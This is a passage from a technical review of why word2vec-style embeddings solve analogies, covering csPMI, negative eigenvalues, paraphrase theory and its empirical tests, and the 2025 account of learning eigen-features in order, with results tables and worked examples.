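| Capitals of well-known countries | −9.8 | 0.3 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Family | −11.2 | 2.9 | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Plurals | −11.8 | 0.6 | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Past tense | −14.8 | 1.0 | 444 | 65.1% |
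| Opposites | −15.6 | 3.0 | 49 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | −15.9 | 4.0 | 19 | 9.2% |

Relations whose pairs have similar csPMI values should be easier to solve, and across the 14 relations, the variance of csPMI had a correlation of −0.70 with accuracy. Similar relations also had similar mean csPMI. As mean csPMI fell, the relations changed gradually from geography to verbs to adjectives. There was no such progression with mean PMI.

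This is evidence for a connection, but the correlation weakens to −0.57 when currencies, by far the least accurate relation, are left out. Accuracy also has a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the median number of co-occurrences, calculated from the same published figures. Accuracy could therefore depend on how common the pairs are, without csPMI being the cause.

They discuss one kind of failure that is plausible whichever theory is right. The analogy "*open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*" makes sense to a person, but each of the four words has several meanings, and the co-occurrence counts combine those meanings.

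### Negative eigenvalues

The assumption that context vectors are multiples of word vectors causes a more basic problem. Call the table that SGNS is fitting T, so that T_ij = PMI(i,j) − ln k. If exact reconstruction and c_w = λv_w both hold, then T_ij = λ v_i·v_j. For any list of numbers a, with one number per word, it follows that

Σ a_i a_j T_ij = λ |Σ a_i v_i|².

The right side is a positive number times a squared length, so it cannot be negative. If a is an eigenvector of T, the left side equals its eigenvalue times Σ a_i², so T cannot have any negative eigenvalues.

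A table for two words shows how this can fail. Suppose *New* and *York* each appear near themselves as often as chance predicts, but near each other e ≈ 2.7 times as often. With k = 1, the table has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−1, 1), so one of its eigenvalues is −1. If the context vectors were multiples of the word vectors, both word vectors would need length zero to produce the zeros on the diagonal, and then their dot product could not be 1.

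Separate context vectors solve the problem. If the word vectors of *New* and *York* are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their context vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 0), then all four dot products are correct. Each context vector is its word vector reflected across the diagonal line between them.

According to Allen and Hospedales, the PMI tables of typical corpora have negative eigenvalues, so word vectors and context vectors cannot be equal. A positive multiple λ doesn't help, because it leaves the signs of the eigenvalues unchanged. Subtracting ln k when k is above 1 can lower the eigenvalues but not raise them, so it cannot remove the negative ones.

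Each diagonal entry of the table is a word's squared length, which cannot be negative, so PMI(w,w) must be at least ln k for every word. If every word also makes up the same share s of its own neighbours, as assumed, then s must be at least k·p(w) for every word. If *the* makes up 5% of the training text and k is 5, every word in the vocabulary must make up at least a quarter of its own neighbours. Discarding frequent words before training would lower this figure, but even a few per cent would be far too high for most words.

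The signs of the eigenvalues also matter when a program builds vectors directly from the PMI table. *A Generative Word Embedding Model and its Low Rank Positive Semidefinite Solution* (2015) illustrates this with two tables for three words, one with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 and the other with −3, 2 and 1. Singular value decomposition ignores the signs, so it gives both tables the same two-dimensional vectors, with the first two words pointing in the same direction. But those words are negatively associated in the second table, and keeping only its positive eigenvalues correctly gives them roughly opposite vectors.

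SGNS can represent negative eigenvalues as well as positive ones because it has two sets of vectors. In *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019) derived how the two sets should be related, assuming that a single transformation that preserves lengths and angles turns every word vector into its context vector. Since PMI is symmetric, applying the transformation twice must return each vector to its starting point. With a suitable choice of axes, the transformation therefore leaves some coordinates unchanged and multiplies the others by −1. Under further assumptions, the PMI table resembles a random symmetric matrix, which has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so about half the coordinates change sign.

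The figure of one half is less certain than the reflection, because it relies on the assumption that word vectors are evenly spread, which later measurements contradict. But other evidence also counts against treating the two sets of vectors as interchangeable. Assylbekov and Takhanov cite two earlier experiments in which forcing the two sets to be equal made SGNS vectors worse. Mimno and Thompson found that most word vectors have negative dot products with most context vectors, which doesn't fit a positive λ either.

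With a reflection, the distance formula is wrong. The expression PMI(x,x) + PMI(y,y) − 2 PMI(x,y) equals the sum of squares of the offset's unreflected coordinates minus the sum of squares of its reflected ones. In two dimensions with the second coordinate reflected, an offset of (3, 3) gives 9 − 9 = 0, the same value as for two identical word vectors. Pairs with the same csPMI can therefore have offsets of very different lengths.

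### Equal sides without a parallelogram

Even if every assumption about the vectors holds, so that equal csPMI means equal distance, the theorem still depends on equal distances producing a parallelogram. The 2018 text required only that the words in every pair be the same distance apart, which would allow the offsets to point in any direction. Allen and Hospedales objected that in more than two dimensions, even a figure whose opposite sides are equal need not be a parallelogram.

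The requirement that the four words be coplanar looks like an answer to this objection, but it isn't enough. Consider two pairs in an ordinary plane:

- the first pair runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with offset (1, 1);
- the second pair runs from (3, 1) to (4, 0), with offset (1, −1).

Both offsets have length √2. The other two sides, from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and from (1, 1) to (4, 0), both have length √10. Opposite sides are equal and the four points lie in one plane, yet the offsets are perpendicular. The sides of length √10 cross, so the figure looks like a bow tie.

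Folding a piece of paper shows why equal opposite sides and coplanar corners don't guarantee a parallelogram. To form a parallelogram, the last point would have to be (4, 2) instead of (4, 0). If you cut out that parallelogram and fold it along the diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the sides keep their lengths. While the paper is partly folded, its four corners don't lie in a plane, so coplanarity rules out those shapes. But once the paper is fully folded, it is flat again, and the corner that was at (4, 2) is at (4, 0).

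The same example shows that the objection also applies in two dimensions. To exclude the crossed figure, a theorem would need a condition on the diagonals. Four points form a parallelogram exactly when the squares of the four sides add up to the squares of the two diagonals. Here the squared sides add up to 2 + 10 + 2 + 10 = 24 and the squared diagonals to 16 + 4 = 20. For the royal analogy, such a condition would involve how often *man* appears near *queen* and *woman* near *king*, which the csPMI conditions leave out.

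The three conditions are therefore not sufficient for a linear analogy. In the other direction, the two csPMI equalities do follow if the four words form an exact parallelogram, the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and the share s is constant. The context vectors need not be multiples of the word vectors. To derive the equalities, we apply the ratio condition with *man*, *king*, *woman* and *queen* as the context word w. The equalities therefore reflect only a small part of the ratio condition, because they involve four context words out of perhaps 100,000.

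### Deleting the pairs from the text

If an analogy requires matching csPMI values, changing how often the paired words co-occur should damage it. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) ran such an experiment in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*. They wanted to know whether a model has to see examples of a relation, such as *Lisbon* in the same sentence as *Portugal*, to solve analogies about it, and did not design the experiment to test the theorem.

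For each semantic relation in the Google set and in BATS, they deleted every sentence in which the two words of a pair occurred together, then trained new vectors on the remaining text. Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, so in a second version they replaced each deleted sentence with two from a reserved part of the corpus, one containing each word. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, so *Lisbon* never appeared in the same sentence as *Portugal*, *Madrid* or *Spain*. In total, they trained 184 sets of vectors, using about 83 days of computing.

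These are the percentages of questions answered correctly on the main corpus, a collection of web text with three billion words and punctuation marks:

| Relation | Original text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | All combinations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 61.7% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Currencies | 8.7% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
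| City and state | 14.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Family | 91.1% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Google average | 51.9% | 43.7% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| BATS average (20 relations) | 18.3% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

Chiang and colleagues call the damage marginal, which is fair for most relations but not all. Accuracy fell by more than a third on capitals of the world and by almost half on questions about cities and states. The results on Wikipedia were similar, where the Google average fell from 59.0% to 52.0% when they deleted the pairs. Sentences containing both words therefore contribute something, but most of the ability to solve analogies remains without them.

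Many of the new mistakes were also close to the right answer. When the example was *Australia* and *Canberra*, vectors trained without the pairs ranked *Madrid* fifth as the capital of *Spain*, behind words that included *Barcelona* and *Valencia*. For questions about world capitals, the expected answer was among the top 50 words 91.2% of the time with the original text, and still 79.2% of the time after the deletions.

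In one case, removing sentences raised accuracy. With the strict version, accuracy on Wikipedia for two-way opposites such as *before* and *after* rose from 29.4% to 44.6%. That version removed over 21 million sentences, about a fifth of the corpus, so the gain may reflect a general change in the text.

These experiments create a serious problem for a condition stated in terms of PMI(x,y). Once no sentence contains both *Lisbon* and *Portugal*, p(x,y) is zero, so the pair's PMI and csPMI are both minus infinity. The same is true of every other pair in the relation and, in the strict version, of the values across pairs, such as csPMI(Lisbon, Madrid). One could still call all these values equal, but the formula would then put every word in the relation infinitely far from the others.

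The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, and no finite vectors can reproduce an entry of minus infinity. It therefore doesn't apply to the altered corpora, and the results from them don't formally contradict it. The main experiments also used CBOW, which the theorem doesn't cover. Chiang and colleagues chose CBOW because it trains about five times as fast as skip-gram, with only a small difference in performance.

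But the same premise excludes ordinary corpora, which also contain many pairs of words that never co-occur. To apply the theorem to real vectors, Ethayarajh and colleagues need a further argument about errors. They point out that, apart from the coplanarity condition, an exact analogy over n pairs requires only n² + 2n entries of the table to be free of reconstruction error. For two pairs that is eight entries: the two pairs themselves, the two combinations across them, and each of the four words with itself. They also argue that the vectors fit frequent pairs more closely, and they use this to explain the low accuracy on currencies.

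The strict version of the experiment removed these entries, except those pairing a word with itself, and most of the analogies still worked. Capitals and countries that never occurred together still gave far better results than currencies did in the original text, so a lack of sentences containing both words cannot be the main reason currencies are difficult. Chiang and colleagues also compared how much the results for individual questions worsened with how often their pairs had originally co-occurred, relative to the frequency of the single words. The correlation averaged only 0.107, though it reached 0.315 for family terms.

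The theorem assumes there is no reconstruction error, but this error may help keep the analogies working. When *Madrid* and *Spain* never occur together, the model has to position their vectors using the other words that occur near them. *Madrid* still appears in sentences about government buildings and busy streets, and *Spain* in sentences about other European countries. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such features for each word separately and that the relation follows from them. Work from 2025 developed this idea into a mathematical account. Vectors that reproduced every entry exactly would also reproduce the missing co-occurrences, which would break the parallelogram.

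## An explanation from paraphrase, and the test of it, 2019 to 2021

None of the theories so far explains why the ratio condition should hold for words like *king*, *man*, *queen* and *woman*. Allen and Hospedales looked for the reason in the words' meanings. They started from the idea that *king* and *woman* together should have much the same neighbours as *man* and *queen* together, since each pair combines a male, a female and royalty. Their theory builds on the paraphrase theory of Gittens and colleagues, but it uses PMI and does not require all words to be equally frequent.

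### From paraphrases to analogies

The theory treats a set of words as a single event, in which all of them appear in the same window of text. The set {*man*, *royal*} then has its own distribution of neighbours, where p(c|man, royal) is the probability of finding the word c near both of them. *King* paraphrases the set if the paraphrase error,

para(c) = ln [p(c|king)/p(c|man, royal)],

is small for every word c in the vocabulary. *King* can be much more common than the set, as long as it has the same neighbours.

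This definition is stricter than that of Gittens and colleagues, who chose the word with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the set, even if it was a poor match. Allen and Hospedales also show that minimising the divergence gives only one equation for the word's vector, which is not enough to determine its hundreds of entries.

Even with a perfect paraphrase, the PMI rows for *man* and *royal* may not add up to the row for *king*, because the words in a set are not independent of each other. The exact relation is

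PMI(king, c) = PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c) + para(c) + cond(c) − mut,

with

cond(c) = ln [p(man, royal|c)/(p(man|c)·p(royal|c))],

mut = ln [p(man, royal)/(p(man)·p(royal))].

The mutual dependence error, mut, is positive if *man* and *royal* appear together more often than they would by chance. The conditional dependence error, cond(c), measures the same tendency near a particular word c. Gittens and colleagues had assumed that cond(c) is zero.

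That assumption is doubtful. Allen reports that Paperno and Baroni had derived a similar formula for two-word phrases in 2016. In 92% of their adjective–noun examples, the correction for dependence was negative, so adding the two rows usually overestimates the PMI of the phrase.

Allen and Hospedales connect paraphrases to analogies by treating a paraphrase as a transformation. If *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*}, then adding *royal* transforms *man* into *king*. They also allow subtraction. As in an equation, subtracting a word from one side is equivalent to adding it to the other, so adding x and subtracting y transforms *man* into *king* if {*man*, x} paraphrases {*king*, y}. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" then means that the same additions and subtractions transform *man* into *king* and *woman* into *queen*.

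This definition doesn't require a word like *royal*. Adding *queen* and subtracting *woman* automatically transforms *woman* into *queen*, because {*woman*, *queen*} and {*queen*, *woman*} are the same set. The same step transforms *man* into *king* only if {*man*, *queen*} paraphrases {*king*, *woman*}.

If {*man*, *queen*} paraphrases {*king*, *woman*}, the analogy holds by definition. The reverse is less certain. Allen and Hospedales acknowledge that if *royal* connects both pairs, the paraphrase holds only to the extent that the dependence errors are small or cancel.

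### The errors for king and queen

For this analogy, the paraphrase error compares the two sets:

para(c) = ln [p(c|man, queen)/p(c|king, woman)].

Let cond(c) and mut now be the dependence errors of {*king*, *woman*}, and cond′(c) and mut′ those of {*man*, *queen*}. For every word c, the theorem is

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + para(c) + cond(c) − cond′(c) − mut + mut′.

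The dependence errors now come in pairs with opposite signs. They largely cancel if *king* and *woman* are about as dependent on each other as *man* and *queen* are, both overall and given each context word. Allen and Hospedales prove that this can happen with the trivial analogy "man is to king as man is to king". *Man* and *king* are not independent, but the two sets are identical, so the total error is zero. When a single word paraphrases a set, as in *man* + *royal*, the dependence errors are not paired and can cancel only by coincidence.

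The theorem is exact for the rows of the PMI table. Extending it to word vectors requires three assumptions. The context vectors must span all the dimensions, and any small set of words must have some chance of appearing together. The third and most important assumption is that converting the sum of two PMI rows to a word vector gives a result close to the sum of the vectors for each row.

If training minimised the plain squared error, this would hold exactly, because each word vector would be a fixed linear function of its PMI row. SGNS uses the sigmoid function, which makes the mapping from PMI row to word vector non-linear. Allen and Hospedales assume without proof that SGNS still preserves addition well enough. They do so partly because word vectors are observed to behave linearly, which is close to assuming what the theory is meant to explain. They conjecture that the same reasoning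 applies to GloVe, though perhaps more weakly.

Compression also makes it harder to infer meaning from vectors. Two sets of words with quite different neighbours could have nearly equal vector sums if compression removes the directions in which they differ.

### A version that preserves addition

Later in 2019, Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, in *What the Vec?*, replaced the SGNS loss with one that preserves addition exactly, plain squared error on the PMI table. They trained 500-entry vectors with each loss on text8, a sample of Wikipedia with about 17 million words. The new loss raised accuracy on the Google analogies from 28.3% to 42.5%, and its vectors agreed better with human ratings of how similar or related words are.

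This result fits the theory, but plain squared error differs from SGNS in more than linearity, because it also removes the extra weight that SGNS gives to frequent pairs. In Levy and Goldberg's 2014 experiments, plain squared error did worse than SGNS, perhaps partly because they replaced negative PMI values with zero. Allen and colleagues kept the negative values and entered −1 for pairs that never occurred.

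Allen and colleagues also give a geometric picture of the errors. The probabilities of a word's possible neighbours add up to 1, so if some neighbours are more likely than usual, others must be less likely. This restricts the PMI rows to a curved surface, but the sum of two rows usually lies off it. The dependence errors measure the gap between the sum and the surface, and the paraphrase error measures the remaining distance along the surface to the row of the single word.

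With squared error, each context vector can also be a reflection of its word vector, with the signs of the coordinates for negative eigenvalues reversed. Unlike Assylbekov and Takhanov's version, this result doesn't require the word vectors to be evenly spread.

The reflection matters for 3CosAdd because it compares word vectors with each other, not with context vectors. In the dot product of two word vectors, the terms from negative eigenvalues have the wrong sign. Averaging each word's vector with its context vector sets those coordinates to zero, which halves the error. This may be why researchers often get better results with the averages.

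Allen and colleagues also use the theory to explain Linzen's finding that reversing a question changes accuracy. They suggest that some words lie in crowded regions, where more wrong answers are close by, and that different dependence errors matter in each direction. The second reason is less convincing, because the gap that keeps the four vectors from forming a parallelogram has the same length whichever word is missing.

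### Searching for the paraphrases in text

Fournier and Dunbar tested the theory on real text in 2021. They also used text8, training 500-entry SGNS vectors on it with a window of five. To stay as close as possible to the PMI table, they used one random word per real pair, drew random words in proportion to their frequency, and kept all occurrences of frequent words.

They first tested the assumption about addition. For each of the 10,000 most frequent words, they computed a vector as a linear function of the word's PMI row and compared it with the real one. The correlation averaged 0.643. It was 0.825 for *king*, one of the best results, but only about 0.55 for many words.

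Fournier and Dunbar concluded that the relation might be linear enough for the theory. This is a generous reading, because a correlation of 0.643 means that the linear function accounts for about 41% of the variation in a typical vector's entries. Some of the mismatch may arise because they replaced infinite PMI values with zero, which treats the missing pairs as if they had occurred exactly as often as chance predicts.

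The paraphrases were a bigger problem, because only 16% of the word sets needed for the BATS analogies ever appeared together within the window. The errors are undefined for the rest. Allen and Hospedales had anticipated such gaps and assumed a corpus and window large enough to avoid them. But Fournier and Dunbar's vectors came from this same text, with the same window, and still solved about as many BATS analogies as expected.

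For the sets that did appear together, Fournier and Dunbar counted which words occurred in the middle of the window and calculated each error for all 71,290 words in the vocabulary. The size of an error in this table is the length of the resulting vector:

| Relation | Paraphrase error | Dependence errors combined | Total error | Median rank of the true set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular plurals | 177 | 1,006 | 1,032 | 1.6 million |
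| Countries and capitals | 124 | 749 | 765 | 2.1 million |
| Adjective to adverb | 122 | 893 | 905 | 3.6 million |
| Adjectives with *un-* | 102 | 856 | 864 | 6.8 million |

The paraphrase error is much smaller than the dependence errors, which is consistent with the theory. But if paraphrase explains why *queen* is the answer, {*man*, *queen*} should also be closer to {*king*, *woman*} than almost any other set is. To test this, Fournier and Dunbar compared one set from each analogy with all of the roughly 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words. The last column shows how the analogy's other set ranked. Its rank was typically in the millions, and the average ranged from 727,000 to 52 million across the 30 relations they tested.

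A rank of 1.6 million out of 100 million is in the closest 2%. A randomly chosen set would have an average rank of 50 million, so for most relations the two sets in an analogy do have more similar neighbours than two random sets. But this similarity is far too weak to pick out the right answer. Even with *man* fixed and only the other word open, there are 10,000 candidates, and 2% of them is 200 words. Fournier and Dunbar also limited the search to sets that shared at least one word with the true set, and the true set still ranked very low.

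The paraphrase error doesn't predict which relations are easy either. It averages 132 for the inflections in their results and 114 for the derivations, although 3CosAdd usually solves far more inflections than derivations.

### How reliable the test is

The exact sizes of the errors deserve some caution because they may depend mainly on how many counts were zero. Fournier and Dunbar replaced each zero count with 10⁻¹⁵ before taking the logarithm, which gives about −34.5. Only 26 such entries out of 71,290 would be enough to produce a paraphrase error of 177. Fournier and Dunbar report that the exact replacement value makes no material difference, within reason.

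The ranking has a similar weakness. To save memory, it used only positive values, so it ignored neighbours that are unusually rare around a set. In the published formula, each value is the logarithm of a probability, which can never be positive, so the program presumably divided by the overall frequency of the set first, as PMI does. A set that appeared only once or twice has very few positive values, which can make it look fairly close to many other sets. Some of the millions of sets that ranked above the true one may have done so only because they are rare.

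A small corpus cannot give a reliable distribution of neighbours for a pair of words. If *king* and *woman* appear together ten times, and so do *man* and *queen*, each pair gives only ten middle words to compare. The two samples could have almost nothing in common even if the true distributions were identical, so the experiment doesn't show that the paraphrases would fail with unlimited text.

It does show that SGNS can solve analogies without them. Whatever the true distributions are, the vectors could only reflect the training text, where most of the required sets never appeared. The deletion experiments of Chiang and colleagues support this. In the strictest version, the words in each set that the theory would compare, such as {*Madrid*, *Portugal*} and {*Lisbon*, *Spain*}, never appeared together in a sentence, and most of the analogies still worked.

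### The three-word terms cancel

The algebra shows why the analogies don't need the paraphrases. By Bayes' rule, p(king, woman|c)/p(king, woman) equals p(c|king, woman)/p(c). Applying this to the set and to the two single words combines the dependence errors of {*king*, *woman*} into

cond(c) − mut = ln [p(c|king, woman)·p(c)/(p(c|king)·p(c|woman))].

The three-word probability p(c|king, woman) is in the numerator here and in the denominator of the paraphrase error, so it drops out when the errors are added. The same happens to p(c|man, queen), and the factors p(c) cancel too. This leaves

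total error = ln [p(c|queen)·p(c|man)/(p(c|king)·p(c|woman))].

Every probability in this formula involves only one word and one neighbour, so pair counts are enough to calculate the formula. It can also be derived directly by subtracting the PMI rows, without mentioning paraphrases. In their proof, Allen and Hospedales introduce the three-word probabilities by adding and subtracting the same terms.

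The total error is zero for every word c exactly when

p(c|queen)/p(c|woman) = p(c|king)/p(c|man),

which is the ratio condition.

For example, suppose *crown* makes up 0.01% of all words. It makes up 0.08% of the neighbours of *king* and of *queen*, and 0.01% of the neighbours of *man* and of *woman*. The ratio condition holds for *crown*. Now suppose that *crown* makes up 0.04% of the words found near *king* and *woman* together, but 0.16% of those near *man* and *queen* together. The paraphrase is poor, with a fourfold difference. With logarithms to base 2, the errors are:

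| Error for *crown* | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase error | log₂ (0.16/0.04) | 2 |
| Dependence within {*king*, *woman*} | log₂ [(0.04 × 0.01)/(0.08 × 0.01)] | −1 |
| Dependence within {*man*, *queen*} | log₂ [(0.16 × 0.01)/(0.01 × 0.08)] | 1 |
| Total | 2 + (−1) − 1 | 0 |

If we change 0.04% to 0.02%, the paraphrase error rises to 3 and the dependence within {*king*, *woman*} falls to −2. The total is still 0, as it would be for any choice of the three-word probabilities.

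### What the theorem explains

Fournier and Dunbar's results do not contradict the theorem. It is an identity, so it holds for any four words whose probabilities are defined, even words that form no analogy, such as *king*, *carburettor*, *Tuesday* and *woman*. Allen writes in his 2022 thesis that the central relationships "are identities that hold for any words" and that only the sizes of the errors vary.

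For the same reason, the theorem explains less than it appears to. A good paraphrase isn't necessary for a parallelogram, as the example with *crown* shows. It isn't sufficient either, because the dependence errors can still be large. In Fournier and Dunbar's figures for regular plurals, eliminating the paraphrase error would only reduce the total from 1,032 to 1,006.

SGNS also does not use the three-word probabilities, because it trains on one word and one neighbour at a time. Two texts with the same pair counts would give it the same loss to minimise, even if the words that appear near *king* and *woman* when the two occur together were completely different in each text. A paraphrase can therefore affect the vectors only through the pair counts.

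The identity also weakens the evidence in the original paper. Allen and Hospedales calculated the errors for *king* − *man* + *woman* on text8 and found, as expected, that the sum of the errors was smallest for *queen*. But that sum is the gap between the calculated point and the candidate word, so it has to be smallest for whichever word is closest, whether or not any paraphrase holds.

Paraphrase could still help explain why people write text in which the ratios match. The ratio condition follows if *king* and *woman* together suit the same contexts as *man* and *queen* together, and the dependence within each pair is also the same. But the equal dependence needs explaining as much as the ratio condition does, and the theory gives no general reason for it. The text8 results also offer little support for the claim that the two pairs suit the same contexts.

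Allen's thesis does not cite Fournier and Dunbar, but parts of it could serve as a partial reply. He considers it problematic to calculate the errors explicitly, because counts of three words together are sparse and subject to sampling error. That is a fair objection to the measured sizes, but it also makes the theory very difficult to test. He also argues that we should not expect exact parallelograms, since they would require strong independence conditions. On this view, the deviations come from the statistics of language and not from a fault in the vectors.

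According to the thesis, the theory does not explain why the test has to exclude the question words or why accuracy varies so much between types of relation, and some relations may not fit the definition of an analogy at all. A transformation leads from one word to only one other, apart from synonyms, but many relations connect a word to several others. A pair of words can also have more than one relation. A kitten is a young cat and is also smaller than a cat, but the single offset between *kitten* and *cat* cannot represent the two relations separately.

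Allen also lists the step from PMI rows to word vectors as unfinished work. The theory assumes that this step preserves enough of the geometry, but does not analyse how SGNS weights the pairs, what its non-linearity does, or how many dimensions the vectors need.

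## Which low-dimensional vectors training reaches, 2025

If the ratio condition holds exactly, the PMI table contains exact parallelograms, but vectors with a few hundred entries can hold only a small part of that table. The theories up to 2021 did not determine which part SGNS keeps. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a close approximation of SGNS in *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning*, later revised and published at NeurIPS. They derived the final vectors, and the order in which training learns them, from only the co-occurrence statistics of the text.

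### Turning the SGNS loss into a squared error

Take two words i and j, and let x be their dot product. If the program draws one random word for each real neighbour, the pair contributes on average

E(x) = −P(i,j) ln σ(x) − P(i)P(j) ln σ(−x)

to the loss. Training starts with small vectors, so x is close to zero at first. Near zero, simple polynomials approximate the logarithms well:

−ln σ(x) ≈ ln 2 − x/2 + x²/8,

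−ln σ(−x) ≈ ln 2 + x/2 + x²/8.

Substituting these into E(x) gives

E(x) ≈ −½[P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)]·x + ⅛[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]·x² + a constant.

Completing the square then turns this into

E(x) ≈ ⅛[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]·(x − M*)² + a constant,

where

M* = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)].

M*, the normalised co-occurrence of the two words, is the difference between how often they co-occur and how often they would by chance, divided by the average of those two frequencies. Minimising the approximate loss means fitting the dot products to a table of M* values, with a squared error for each pair of words. Karkada and colleagues call the approximation quartic because x is a sum of products of two vector entries, so x² contains products of four.

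The approximation is still reasonable at a dot product of 2, where the true penalty −ln σ(x) for a real pair is 0.127 and the approximate one is 0.193. At 5 it fails badly, since the true penalty is 0.007 and the approximate one is 1.3. But M* always lies between −2 and 2, so minimizing the approximate loss does not push the model toward dot products that large.

### M* and PMI

In terms of the co-occurrence ratio M, the formula becomes M* = 2(M − 1)/(M + 1), while PMI is ln M. The two are nearly equal for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, and they diverge for strong associations:

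| Co-occurrence compared with chance | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | minus infinity |
| Half as often | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 4 times as often | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 16 times as often | 1.76 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 times as often | 2.00 | 6.91 |

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, write the relation as

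PMI = M* + M*³/12 + M*⁵/80 + …,

so the difference is tiny when M* is small. They also point out that the limits of −2 and 2 make M* much better suited to least-squares fitting. In the PMI table, a pair that co-occurs 1,000 times as often as chance has a squared entry about 100 times as large as that of a pair at twice chance. In the M* table it is only nine times as large. A low-rank approximation of PMI therefore spends much of its limited capacity on a small number of extreme entries.

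This is a problem for the theory of analogies, because the ratio condition produces exact parallelograms in PMI but not in M*. In the earlier worked example, the co-occurrence ratios with *duke* were 16 for *king*, 4 for *queen*, 2 for *man* and 1/2 for *woman*. The corresponding M* values are 1.76, 1.20, 0.67 and −0.67, so *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 0.43 instead of the 1.20 for *queen*.

The error nearly disappears in contexts with weaker associations. If being royal multiplies a word's association with some context by 1.2, being male multiplies it by 1.1, and being female divides it by 1.1, the sum gives 0.085, very close to the 0.087 for *queen*. The parallelograms remain nearly intact in M* if most words in the vocabulary are more like this context than like *duke*.

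### The final vectors

The approximate loss still weights each pair by P(i,j) + P(i)P(j), so frequent pairs count for more. With arbitrary weights, finding the best low-rank approximation is a computationally hard problem, as Gillis and Glineur proved in 2011. Karkada and colleagues avoid it by multiplying each pair's loss by 1/[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)], which gives every pair equal weight. They also give each word a single vector, used both when it is the target and when it is a neighbour. The loss is then proportional to

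Σ (v_i·v_j − M*_ij)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem did not apply to SGNS, but it does apply to this loss. If M* has eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of length one, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … from largest to smallest, then the best d-dimensional vector for word i is

v_i = (√λ₁·u₁(i), √λ₂·u₂(i), …, √λ_d·u_d(i)),

where u₁(i) is the entry for word i in the first eigenvector. This requires the top d eigenvalues to be positive. Rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution, since rotation leaves the dot products unchanged.

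The two-word table from the introduction, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), shows how the formula works. Its eigenvectors of length one are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. In one dimension, both words get the number √3/√2 ≈ 1.22, and their dot product is 1.5. In two dimensions, the words get (1.22, 0.71) and (1.22, −0.71). Their dot product is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and each word's dot product with itself is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, both as in the table.

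Each coordinate therefore corresponds to one eigenvector of M*, and Karkada and colleagues call these directions eigen-features. A larger model has all the eigen-features of a smaller one, plus more. If the axes have not been rotated, deleting the last 100 coordinates of the 200-entry vectors gives the 100-entry vectors.

### Learning one direction at a time

The theorem describes where training ends, and a further calculation describes how it gets there. Let u be the amount of an eigenvalue λ that the vectors have learned so far. It starts at a small value u₀, and in suitable units of time it changes at the rate

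du/dt = 2u(λ − u).

While u is small, it grows exponentially, and it grows faster for larger λ. As u approaches λ, the growth stops. The solution is the S-shaped curve

u(t) = λ/[1 + (λ/u₀ − 1)e^(−2λt)],

which reaches half its final height at about

t = ln(λ/u₀)/(2λ).

Doubling the eigenvalue roughly halves the learning time. Suppose two eigenvalues are 10 and 5, and both directions start at one millionth. The first direction is half learned at time 0.81 and the second at 1.54. At time 1.1, the model has learned 99.7% of the first direction and only about 1% of the second, so the word vectors vary almost entirely along a single line. They spread into a plane as the model learns the second direction, then into three dimensions, and so on until the model has used all d dimensions.

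With larger starting values, the stages overlap. If both directions start at 0.1 instead of one millionth, the model has learned two thirds of the second by the time it has learned 99% of the first. In Karkada and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell in visible steps only when the starting values were small enough.

One consequence is that stopping training early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions, because both leave out the directions with smaller eigenvalues. Another is that a relation can be absent for a long time and then appear quite quickly. The first version of the paper reported that accuracy on a relation stays at zero in small models and rises abruptly at a size that differs between relations. Its formula for estimating that size worked well in simulations. However, the test counts an answer only if it ranks first, which could make a gradual improvement look sudden.

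Saxe and colleagues derived S-shaped learning curves in 2014 for two-layer linear networks trained on labelled examples. The new derivation covers training on unlabelled text. Based on a similar expansion, Karkada and colleagues expect the same steps in SimCLR, an algorithm that learns from unlabelled images, where earlier experiments had found stepwise learning without a full explanation. The steps depend on how the loss weights errors. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), one choice of weights makes a related model, which predicts the next word, learn all the directions at once.

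### The test on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and the approximate model on two billion words from English Wikipedia, after discarding articles of fewer than 500 words. They used 200-entry vectors, a window of 32 words and a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words. For word2vec, they kept the usual treatment of frequent words but drew only one random word for each real neighbour. They also calculated vectors directly from the tables of M*, positive PMI and PMI, without training on word pairs.

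Besides the Google analogies, they used two word-similarity tests, MEN and WordSim353. Both contain pairs of words that people have ranked by similarity, and the score is the correlation between the human ranking and the model's.

| Vectors | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec (SGNS) | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
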